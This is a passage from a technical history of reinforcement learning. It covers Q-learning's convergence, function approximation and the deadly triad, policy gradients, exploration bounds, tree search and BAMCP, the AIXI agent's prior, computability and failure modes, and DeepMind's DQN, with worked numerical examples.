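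Their proof uses an imaginary deck of cards, each recording one step of the agent's experience, with the oldest near the bottom. To simulate action $a$ in state $s$, a dealer searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, accepts it with a probability equal to its step size, and otherwise keeps looking. The accepted card gives the reward and the next state, and the game continues with the cards below it. The Q-values after $n$ steps are exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real world, so its optimal values do too.

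The theorem does not establish how fast Q-learning converges. In the two-state world with $\gamma = 0.9$, state B gives a reward of 2 at every step forever, so its value is 20. Value iteration gets within 0.01 of that value after 73 sweeps. Q-learning with step sizes of $1/n$ reaches only 10.6 after a thousand visits to B and 15.3 after a million. A constant step size of 0.1 gets within 0.01 after about 760 visits, which helps explain why engineers often use one. However, with a constant step size, the estimates never settle completely if rewards are random.

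The requirement to try everything is also hard to meet. Suppose the agent in state A starts with every estimate at 0, tries staying first, and from then on always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its estimate for staying climbs to 10, and it never discovers that going to B is worth 18. If it does go, it can't come back to try anything else in A, so someone has to restart it there. Watkins and Dayan note that the theorem allows such restarts, because the steps don't have to form one continuous run.

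### Formulas in place of tables

Q-learning still needs a table, and a table for backgammon would have more than $10^{20}$ entries. Function approximation replaces it with a formula $\hat v(s, w)$, whose adjustable weights $w$ are far fewer than the states. The TD rule then changes the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',w) - \hat v(s,w)\,\big]\,\nabla_w \hat v(s,w)$$

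The last factor, the gradient, is how much the estimate for $s$ changes as each weight changes. One update changes the estimates of many states at once. This lets an agent judge a position it has never seen, but correcting one estimate can make another less accurate.

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* contain a very small example of how badly this can go. There is a single weight $w$. The formula values one state at $w$ and its successor at $2w$, and no reward ever arrives, so the correct weight is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an update on the step between the two states gives

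$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0 + 0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

If $w$ starts at 10, it is 10.8 after one update and 21.6 after ten, and it keeps growing without limit. Each update raises the first state's value towards the second's, but the two share a weight, so the second state's value rises twice as fast. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In this example the weight diverges whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

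$w$ grows because the agent keeps learning from this step and never from what happens next. Suppose the run ends after the second state, and the agent also learns from that step. The target is 0, the estimate is $2w$ and the gradient is 2, so the update multiplies $w$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.6$. Each pair of updates then multiplies $w$ by 0.648, so $w$ shrinks toward 0.

Three ingredients together make divergence possible, a combination that the slides call the "deadly triad":

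- function approximation, so that states share weights;
- bootstrapping, which means learning an estimate from other estimates, as TD learning and value iteration both do;
- off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from steps chosen in another way.

According to *Off-policy methods with approximation*, any two of these can be combined safely. The instability doesn't come from randomness, exploration or complicated formulas. In Leemon Baird's 1995 example, a linear formula with eight weights can represent the correct values of all seven states exactly. All rewards are zero and the transition probabilities are known, yet uniform sweeps through the states drive the weights to infinity for any positive step size.

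Fitting the formula more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem either. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy changed the one-weight example so that the second state ends the run with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise repeats. They chose the best-fitting $w$ in each round instead of taking a small step. Each round multiplies $w$ by $\gamma(6 - 4\varepsilon)/5$, which is 1.109 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

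They also proved in 1997 that TD learning with a linear formula does converge if the agent learns from states in proportion to how often its policy visits them. The mean squared error is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest the formula allows, or ten times at $\gamma = 0.9$. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for tables. It applies to predicting one policy's returns, and a formula that fits those returns poorly may rank the actions wrongly.

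Q-learning is off-policy by design, so adding function approximation completes the triad. The slides mention no known case of Q-learning diverging when the agent mostly took the actions it rated highest, but no proof rules one out. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, from 1992, came close to the strength of the best human backgammon players without a convergence guarantee. It trained a neural network on games against itself and chose its moves with the same evaluations it was training. This avoids the off-policy ingredient, but the 1997 theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

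### Climbing to a better policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without first working out which action has the highest value. The policy is a formula $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the agent completes a run and then makes this change for each action it took:

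$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction to change $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $G$ is the return that followed the action. Actions that preceded high returns therefore become more likely. For undiscounted tasks that end, the average of these changes points in the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

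A single run gives a poor estimate of that average. If two actions lead to returns of 100 and 101, a run with either one makes the chosen action more likely by about the same amount, and it takes many runs to tell which is better. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from every return turns the two returns into $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ without changing the average direction. A learned value function makes a good baseline. An actor–critic method combines an adjustable policy with a learned value function, and the pole-balancing program of 1983 already had both parts.

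Bellman's equation takes a maximum over all actions, which is hard to compute when an action is a motor torque that can take any value in a range. A policy gradient doesn't require this maximum, or require the agent to see the whole state. But the formula averages over the current policy's actions, so experience from earlier versions of the policy soon becomes misleading, and the agent has to keep collecting more.

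The guarantee that goes is that of finding the best policy. Suppose an agent passes two junctions that it can't tell apart, and its policy has one parameter, the probability $p$ of turning right. Two right turns pay 3, two left turns pay 2, and one of each pays nothing. The expected return is

$$3p^2 + 2(1-p)^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 2$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.4$ and rises on both sides. An agent that starts at $p = 0.5$ moves to 1 and earns 3, but one that starts at 0.3 moves to 0, where it earns 2 and no small change to its policy would earn more.

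A flat landscape is just as bad. If a reward of 1 comes only after 50 correct choices in a row, each between two options, a policy that picks each option with equal probability succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ runs. The slope of the expected return with respect to each of the 50 probabilities of choosing correctly is about $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$. In practice, every return is 0, so the policy gets no signal.

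### Cheaper ways to explore

None of these methods determines which unfamiliar actions are worth trying. A Bayes-optimal agent works this out by solving Bellman's equation for the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Practical agents replace that calculation with a simple rule.

The simplest way to explore is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time, and a random one with a small probability $\varepsilon$, such as 0.05. If $\varepsilon$ stays above zero and the agent can always get back to every state, it tries every action in every state infinitely often, as the Q-learning theorem requires, but this can take a very long time. Suppose there are 20 rooms in a row, each with one door to the next room and one back to the first, and the only reward lies beyond the last room. Until the agent finds the reward, it has nothing to guide it, and choosing doors at random takes about 2.1 million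 steps on average. With 40 rooms it takes about 2.2 trillion. An agent that remembers where each door led, and heads for doors it hasn't tried, needs at most 230 steps for the 20 rooms.

Optimism produces that second kind of behaviour. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in the early 2000s, counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until that count reaches $m$, the algorithm assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward for ever. It then uses ordinary planning to find the best policy for the resulting model. Either this policy earns nearly the best possible return, or it is likely to soon reach an action tried fewer than $m$ times. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the agent can make at most $SAm$ such tries, which limits the number of poor steps. The earlier E3 algorithm, by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, uses the same principle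 but decides explicitly at each stage whether to explore or exploit.

*PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Littman and four co-authors, 2006) puts the best bounds for earlier algorithms at about $S^2A$ poor steps, for $S$ states and $A$ actions, and proves a bound of about $SA$ for a variant of Q-learning. The earlier algorithms estimate a full model, with a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, while the variant stores only one value for each state and action. For 10,000 states and four actions, the bounds are 400 million and 40,000, before multiplying by large factors that depend on the required accuracy and the length of the horizon. The result holds for one unbroken run of experience, without restarts or a simulator. This is the most demanding setting in the online list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, which sorts such theorems by how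 the agent may sample its world.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on $S$ without further assumptions. If an untried action in any state might lead to a large reward, and experience in other states doesn't help locate it, the agent has to check every state. The lower limit on worst-case regret, roughly $\sqrt{HSAT}$, also grows with $S$. Leaving constants aside, this limit means that a learner with 10,000 states, four actions and runs of 100 steps needs about $4 \times 10^{10}$ steps in the worst case before its average loss can fall to 0.01 a step. A later generalisation of E3 replaces the number of states with the number of neighbourhoods in which the world behaves similarly, but the agent then has to know which states are similar.

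These bounds also differ from the Bayesian objective because they compare the agent with the best policy for its actual world, however improbable that world seemed at the start. In the uncertain two-state world where B is good with probability 0.2, the Bayes-optimal agent stays in A, but an optimistic agent visits B. The optimistic agent will find out if B is good, but its average return is 9.43 instead of 10.

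Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for medical trials in 1933, maintains Bayesian beliefs without computing the Bayes-optimal plan. The agent draws one world at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Guez and colleagues describe a version for MDPs that draws a new world at every step. The method only requires solving ordinary MDPs, and the agent explores less as its beliefs narrow. But the agent ignores how long it can use what it learns. With one pull left on the earlier pair of slot machines, a player should choose the one with the known 0.55 chance of paying. Thompson sampling picks the uncertain machine 45% of the time, which lowers the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.5275 and yields information the player can never use.

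### Searching only from the current state

An agent only needs to choose an action for its current state, not a policy for every state at once. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent can find a nearly optimal action in time that doesn't depend on the number of states. The agent needs a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a random next state.

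Their algorithm, sparse sampling, calls the simulator $C$ times for each of the $k$ actions in the current state. It does the same from each of the resulting states, and so on to a depth of $H$ steps. It values the states at the bottom at 0 and works back up with a sampled form of Bellman's equation:

$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s_i) \Big]$$

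Here $s_1, \dots, s_C$ are the sampled next states for action $a$, and the average over them replaces the exact sum over all possible next states. A small sample can give a good estimate of the average value of the possible next states even if it misses nearly all of them, just as an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

The running time is proportional to $(kC)^H$. With two actions and three samples each, a tree five steps deep has 7,776 states at the bottom, and one ten steps deep has 60 million. The theorem requires much larger values of $C$ and $H$. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, $H$ is 79 and $C$ is about 55 billion, so the bound on the running time is about $10^{872}$. The constants in such proofs are pessimistic, but Kearns and colleagues also proved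 that the exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable. In a binary tree of depth $H$ with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf, any planner that has only a simulator needs on the order of $2^H$ calls to find the reward.

They suggest several ways to reduce the computation. Sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root. If the agent already has a rough value function, using it instead of zeros at the bottom of the tree may make a shallower search sufficient. A learned value function and a search can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses.

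Monte Carlo tree search spends its simulations unevenly, on the branches that look most promising. In the version called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, each simulation moves down the tree by choosing the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return of earlier simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$. $N(s)$ counts the visits to $s$, $N(s,a)$ counts how many of them chose $a$, and a larger $c$ gives more weight to rarely tried actions. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has tried one action 90 times with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the next simulation takes the second action. When a simulation reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state and follows a simple policy from there to estimate the return. The search then updates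 the averages along the path.

UCT finds the optimal action if it runs enough simulations. Guez and colleagues point out that there is no useful bound on how many it needs, and that it can go wrong for long periods if the best line of play starts with moves that look poor. It has still worked very well in many domains, including Go.

### Tree search over beliefs

The same search can run on the Bayes-adaptive MDP, where each state in the tree includes what the agent would have learned by then. A direct implementation applies Bayes' rule at every simulated step, which is slow for all but the simplest priors. In 2012, Guez and colleagues introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), an algorithm that avoids these repeated updates.

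Each simulation draws one complete world from the agent's current beliefs and uses it throughout. The simulations that reach a point deeper in the tree then reflect the correct beliefs there, without any calculation to update them. For the slot machine whose chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each simulation draws a chance and then simulates a pull. Simulations with a high chance win more often, so they make up more of those that continue past a win. The average chance among the simulations that won is 2/3, which Bayes' rule also gives after one win.

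BAMCP also generates only the parts of a sampled world that the simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster on a maze. It guides the later part of each simulation with a policy that Q-learning has learned from the agent's real experience. Guez and colleagues prove that the search converges to the Bayes-optimal action as the number of simulations grows. The number needed may be exponential, so this result is consistent with the proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard.

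BAMCP was compared with other Bayesian planners on four small tasks, with at most 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. In a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect, BAMCP earned a total reward of 965 over 20,000 steps. The best of the other planners under the same time limit earned 671. Earlier published results were 818 for an older method with no recorded planning time and 195 for a form of Q-learning that explores by favouring better-looking actions. On a 10-by-10 grid with one rewarding square, BAMCP earned 32.7 and the next best planner earned 21.8. In a nine-state world with two loops, BAMCP was only slightly ahead, with 387.6 against 386. BAMCP used the same exploration constant on every task, while the other planners used the best settings found for each.

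The maze had only 264 states, but a fifth test had infinitely many. The agent moved over an endless grid in which every row and column had its own hidden richness, and the chance of a reward in a square was the product of the two. When the agent found a reward, it therefore learned something about every other square in that row and column. Planners that solve a whole sampled or average world, as Thompson sampling does, can't be applied directly to infinitely many states. BAMCP collected more reward the longer it planned. It collected less when the settings for rows and columns were swapped in its prior, so its advantage depended on someone having described the right family of worlds in advance.

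### What each simplification costs

Most working agents combine several of these simplifications, and a guarantee proved for one often fails when another is added. For example, Q-learning's guarantee fails once a formula replaces the table.

| Simplification | What it replaces | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning and Q-learning | The exact average over next states, in full sweeps | No model needed; the cost of a step doesn't grow with the number of states | Q-learning reaches the optimum only in the limit, with a table and endless trials of every action |
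| Function approximation | One stored value per state | Estimates for states the agent has never seen | Estimates may diverge, or settle on wrong values |
| Policy gradients | The search for the best action in each state | Works with continuous actions and partly hidden states | May stop at a local optimum or get no signal; needs fresh experience |
| Random exploration | The value of information in the Bayes-optimal plan | Almost no computation | Can need exponentially many steps to find a reward |
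| Optimism (E3, R-max) | The same | A polynomial limit on the number of poor steps | The limit grows with the number of states; explores even where the prior makes it a bad bet |
| Thompson sampling | The same | Uses the prior but solves only ordinary MDPs | Ignores how long the agent can use what it learns |
| Sparse sampling | Values for all states | Nearly optimal actions at a cost independent of the number of states | Needs a simulator; cost exponential in the horizon |
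| Monte Carlo tree search | A search of equal depth and width everywhere | Concentrates on promising actions | No useful limit on how long a poor choice can last |
| BAMCP | Exact planning over beliefs | Approximates Bayes-optimal exploration in seconds per step | Optimal only in the limit; depends on a good prior |

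## AIXI, the optimal agent no computer can run (2000 to 2026)

The Bayesian planner BAMCP collected less reward when its prior described the wrong family of worlds. Any Bayesian agent has this weakness, because a world that its prior leaves out never gains probability, whatever the agent sees. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has a prior that includes every world a computer program could simulate, so it avoids this weakness in all of those worlds.

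### A prior over programs

The prior comes from work on prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from coin flips. Solomonoff's prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output starts with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Coin flips produce a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. A short program can print a string of a million ones, so that string has a high prior probability. A typical random string of the same length has a tiny prior probability because hardly any program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The Kolmogorov complexity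 of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence of bits, and a predictor that uses this prior always guesses the more likely next bit. The prior probability of the sequence so far never falls below $2^{-1000}$, because that program alone contributes that much. Each time the predictor guesses wrong, it had given the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence falls by at least half. The predictor can therefore guess wrong at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is. If the sequence is partly random, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, as long as those are computable.

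A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, but any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length. If that interpreter takes 500 bits, the limit on mistakes rises from 1,000 to at most 1,500.

### The equation

AIXI applies the same prior to programs that respond to actions. Such a program $q$ reads the agent's actions and outputs an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ after each one. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, replaces the unknown true probabilities in the planning equation with this prior. For an agent that lives until step $m$, the action at step $t$ is

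$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right:

1. The last sum gives the weight of one complete history, past and future. It includes only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has already seen and then continue with this particular future.
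2. The square bracket is the total reward in that future.
3. The remaining symbols alternate, one pair per step. Each $\sum$ adds up over what the world might do, and each $\max$ picks the agent's best reply. Every $\max$ comes after the observations before it, so the plan takes into account what the agent will have learned by then.

Suppose that only two programs still fit the agent's history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The longer program has a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Under both programs, the left button gives a reward of 1. The right button gives nothing under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. With one step to go, left is worth 1 and right is worth $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, so AIXI presses left. With two steps to go, pressing left twice is worth 2. Pressing right first is worth 0.8, and the agent learns from the result which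 program is correct. The second press is then worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$, for a total of 2.4. AIXI therefore presses right first, without a separate rule for exploring.

The equation also covers worlds that involve chance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that, for sequence prediction, the sum over programs agrees up to a constant factor with a sum over probability distributions $\nu$, each weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$. AIXI doesn't need the Markov assumption because its state is its whole history.

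### What AIXI is best at

AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, weighted by the prior. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter, that this does not mean the highest reward in every individual world, which no agent could achieve. In one computable world, pressing left at the first step gives a reward of 1 forever and pressing right gives nothing forever, and in another the buttons are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, and it cannot undo a mistake. A predictor can recover from every wrong guess, which is why Solomonoff's limit on mistakes has no counterpart for agents.

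Hutter and Shane Legg turned this average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in world $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Results in a world of complexity 10 count 1,024 times as much as results in a world of complexity 20. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. The score itself is incomputable, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a version that could serve as a practical test.

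The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend the principle by observing that people generally consider it rational, which is a weak reason for giving one environment a thousand times the weight of another.

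### Why no program can compute it

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give a short proof by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If one could, a second program could simulate a world that runs the first and gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. Once the agent does anything else, the world gives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

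This world is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's prior. AIXI earns nothing there, and as it learns this, the value it expects from its own policy eventually falls below $w$. But this world always fits what AIXI has seen, so its probability never falls below $w$. Doing something else is therefore worth at least $w$, and AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

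Leike and Hutter then measure how far beyond computation AIXI lies. They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. The levels that matter here are:

- Level 1, computable: a program outputs the right answer and stops.
- Level 2, limit-computable: a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has done so.
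- Level 3: a program can settle on the right answer in this way only with an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given ordinary program ever stops.
- Level 4: the program needs a stronger oracle, which answers the same question about programs that use the first oracle.

The table gives an upper bound on the level of each kind of agent. "Nearly optimal" means within a fixed margin of the best value, however small the margin.

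| Agent | Exactly optimal | Nearly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its world, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an endless, discounted future, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| The same with a revised definition of value | 3 | 2 |

Exact optimality is one level harder to compute because of ties. If the values of two actions agree to a million decimal places, they might still differ at the next one, so no finite calculation can confirm that they are equal. An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this problem because it can take either action.

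The original definition is one level harder to compute because it counts rewards only in futures that continue forever, and some programs stop producing output, as if the world had ended. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter count every reward the agent receives, which corrects this choice and makes a nearly optimal AIXI limit-computable. They prove that under the original definition, some choices of universal machine put even a nearly optimal AIXI beyond level 2.

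A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm, which returns its current answer whenever it is stopped. The algorithm could run more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, revising its preferred action as results come in. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal that isn't limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research. But limit computability gives no estimate of how wrong the current answer is, and Hutter calls the convergence too slow for any direct practical use.

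### Versions that run

Hutter also constructed a computable agent, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of length at most $l$ that use at most $t$ computing steps per action. Each program is a policy, rather than a possible world, and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* keeps only the policies for which it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that they never overestimate their reward, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as every policy within the limits that has such a proof. A policy that acts well but whose estimates lack such a proof may still earn more reward.

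Choosing each action takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ computing steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, about as much as 12 characters of text, and each policy can use a billion steps, the total is about $1.3 \times 10^{39}$ steps. A machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action, and one more bit of program length would double that time. Before the first action, AIXI*tl* also has to check every possible proof up to the maximum length, which Hutter expects to take even longer.

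Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an agent that runs on an ordinary computer by replacing both halves of the equation. For planning, they used a version of the tree search UCT in which each node is a history instead of a state. For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with context trees. A context tree branches on the latest bit, then on the bit before it, and so on, and stores a probability for the next bit at the end of each branch. There are 458,330 different trees with a depth of at most five bits. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth exactly, with more weight on simpler trees, in time proportional to that depth. The agent cannot use a regularity that depends on anything further back than the depth allows.

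They tested the agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, on nine small tasks without telling it the rules of any of them:

- three mazes, in two of which every position looks the same to the agent;
- two versions of a puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors;
- noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random;
- rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent;
- Kuhn poker, a simplified card game;
- a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only part of the maze.

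In the basic tiger puzzle, the agent had to discover for itself that it should listen more than once before opening a door. The right door gives a reward of 10, and the wrong one gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report therefore has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right rises to 97% and the expected reward of opening the door is about 6.7.

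With enough experience, MC-AIXI-CTW came close to optimal play on the smaller tasks. In Pacman it improved but did not reach optimal play. One of AIXI's main attractions is that, in theory, it needs no exploration rule. But limited computation let MC-AIXI-CTW plan only a short way ahead, so it placed no value on information that would become useful only after that. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take exploratory actions from time to time, as Q-learning does.

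### Priors that make AIXI fail

AIXI may behave badly even with unlimited computing power. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable policy, however poor, and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior assigns about 99% of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. The remaining 1% goes to the usual mixture of worlds, so every computable world still has some weight.

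If the highest possible value is 1, departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that. It might forever play a slot machine that pays 2% of the time and never try one that always pays. Its observations can't correct the belief, because the threatening world and the usual mixture make the same predictions as long as AIXI follows the policy, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. Similarly, the Bayes-optimal agent in the uncertain two-state world never left A when its prior made a good B too unlikely.

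For prediction, the choice of universal machine matters only up to a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor always sees the next bit and can correct its errors, but an agent doesn't observe what would have followed from an action it never takes. The choice of machine also undermines the Legg–Hutter score, because an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine defines the score, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some machine.

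Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy there is a computable world that rewards its choices and punishes other choices.

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that the harmful machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring two machines to have short interpreters for each other doesn't provide one, because someone still has to choose the machine to compare with. In the 99% example, the harmful machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one.

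A more constructive reply is to add exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp follows the Bayesian plan but sometimes explores for a while. Its average shortfall from the best value achievable from its current situation goes to zero in every computable world, whichever universal machine defines its prior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a limit-computable agent with this kind of guarantee. However, BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to lower its reward or be dangerous. The guarantee also doesn't penalize an agent for walking into a trap with no exit, because it only compares the agent with the best it could do from inside the trap.

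A forum discussion, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, suggests that an operator could override the agent's choices during a long training phase to show it that disobedience goes unpunished, which would refute the threat in the example. But for any fixed length of training, the same construction gives a prior in which the punishment starts only afterwards. Long enough training helps with a given prior, but no single length is enough for all priors, so AIXI remains optimal only relative to its prior.

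### Pretraining as an approximation

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy for an arbitrary prior may be to collect as much data as possible from sources that matter to people and train a general predictor on it. They argue that the makers of large language models already do something similar.

Their argument begins with prediction. Recent theory shows that an agent can use its predictor for most of what AIXI does. For example, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) predicts its return directly, rounded to one of a fixed number of levels, instead of modelling the world that produces it. Pretraining also teaches a language model to predict, by adjusting it to reduce its log-loss. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the next item a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave 1/8. The total loss over a text is the length to which the model could compress it. On any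 computable sequence $x$, Solomonoff's predictor has a total loss of at most $K(x)$ bits, the length of the shortest program that generates $x$, so it compresses the sequence about as well as that program does.

On this reading, pretraining on internet-scale data approximates universal prediction with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale. AIXI's other half is planning, so the next step is to add search and explicit decision-making, which use more computing when the model runs. Genewein and colleagues leave open how closely today's agent software matches this design, and how much models learn to plan implicitly from training with rewards. They conclude that the current approach might go well beyond human level without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

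The argument shows that a path to better approximations exists, but gives little indication of how much computing power it would require. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. For example, each doubling of AIXI*tl*'s computing budget lets it consider programs one bit longer. The researchers add that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress has come from learned shortcuts that make search more efficient. Universal prediction theory does not guarantee that a neural network will find such shortcuts.

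Predicting other people's recorded decisions also differs from making decisions. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug because of a test result that the records omit. A model trained on those records learns that patients who receive the drug usually have the disease it treats. If the model then prescribes the drug, it may treat its own prescription as evidence of the disease. Genewein and colleagues list this among the problems that might require major changes to current methods, although they say newer models have improved somewhat on all of them.

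AIXI's prior includes only computable worlds. Because AIXI is incomputable, the prior leaves out any world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and reason about other agents like themselves.

Genewein and colleagues also say that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training method together, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data. A trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. The language model may still do better on a particular set of tests, but as the range of tasks widens, AIXI eventually overtakes any more specialised method. AIXI also keeps learning from every step it takes, while a typical language model's weights stay fixed after training. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning,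 very long tasks and robust planning among the clear practical weaknesses of today's models, and say that scaling up pretraining alone will not produce human-level general intelligence.

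## Agents that mastered games, and what it cost (2013 to 2020)

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. With the same settings for every game, it outscored earlier learning programs on six and an expert human player on three. DQN combined function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, known together as the "deadly triad", so nothing guaranteed that its estimates would converge.

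### Q-learning with a neural network

DQN takes in the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs an estimated return for each joystick action. Each update changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

$$\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]^2$$

The bracket is the usual Q-learning error, except that the target uses an older copy of the weights, $\theta^-$.

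DQN stores recent experience, up to a million frames, in a replay memory and trains on random batches of 32 steps from it. One step can therefore contribute to many updates, and a batch isn't a run of nearly identical frames. Mnih and colleagues also wanted to avoid a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If the network favours moving left, its newest experience comes mostly from the left of the screen, and if it starts to favour moving right, the new data shifts to the right. A large memory reduces this effect because it averages the training data over many past versions of the policy.

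The older weights keep the target still while the network moves towards it. In the version DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, a separate target network holds these weights, and the program refreshes them from the current network at intervals. This steadies learning, but weights can still grow without limit. In the earlier example with a single weight $w$, where one state has the value $w$ and its successor $2w$, growth is slower than before but doesn't stop. A frozen target pulls $w$ from 10 towards 18, and after the next refresh the target is 32.4.

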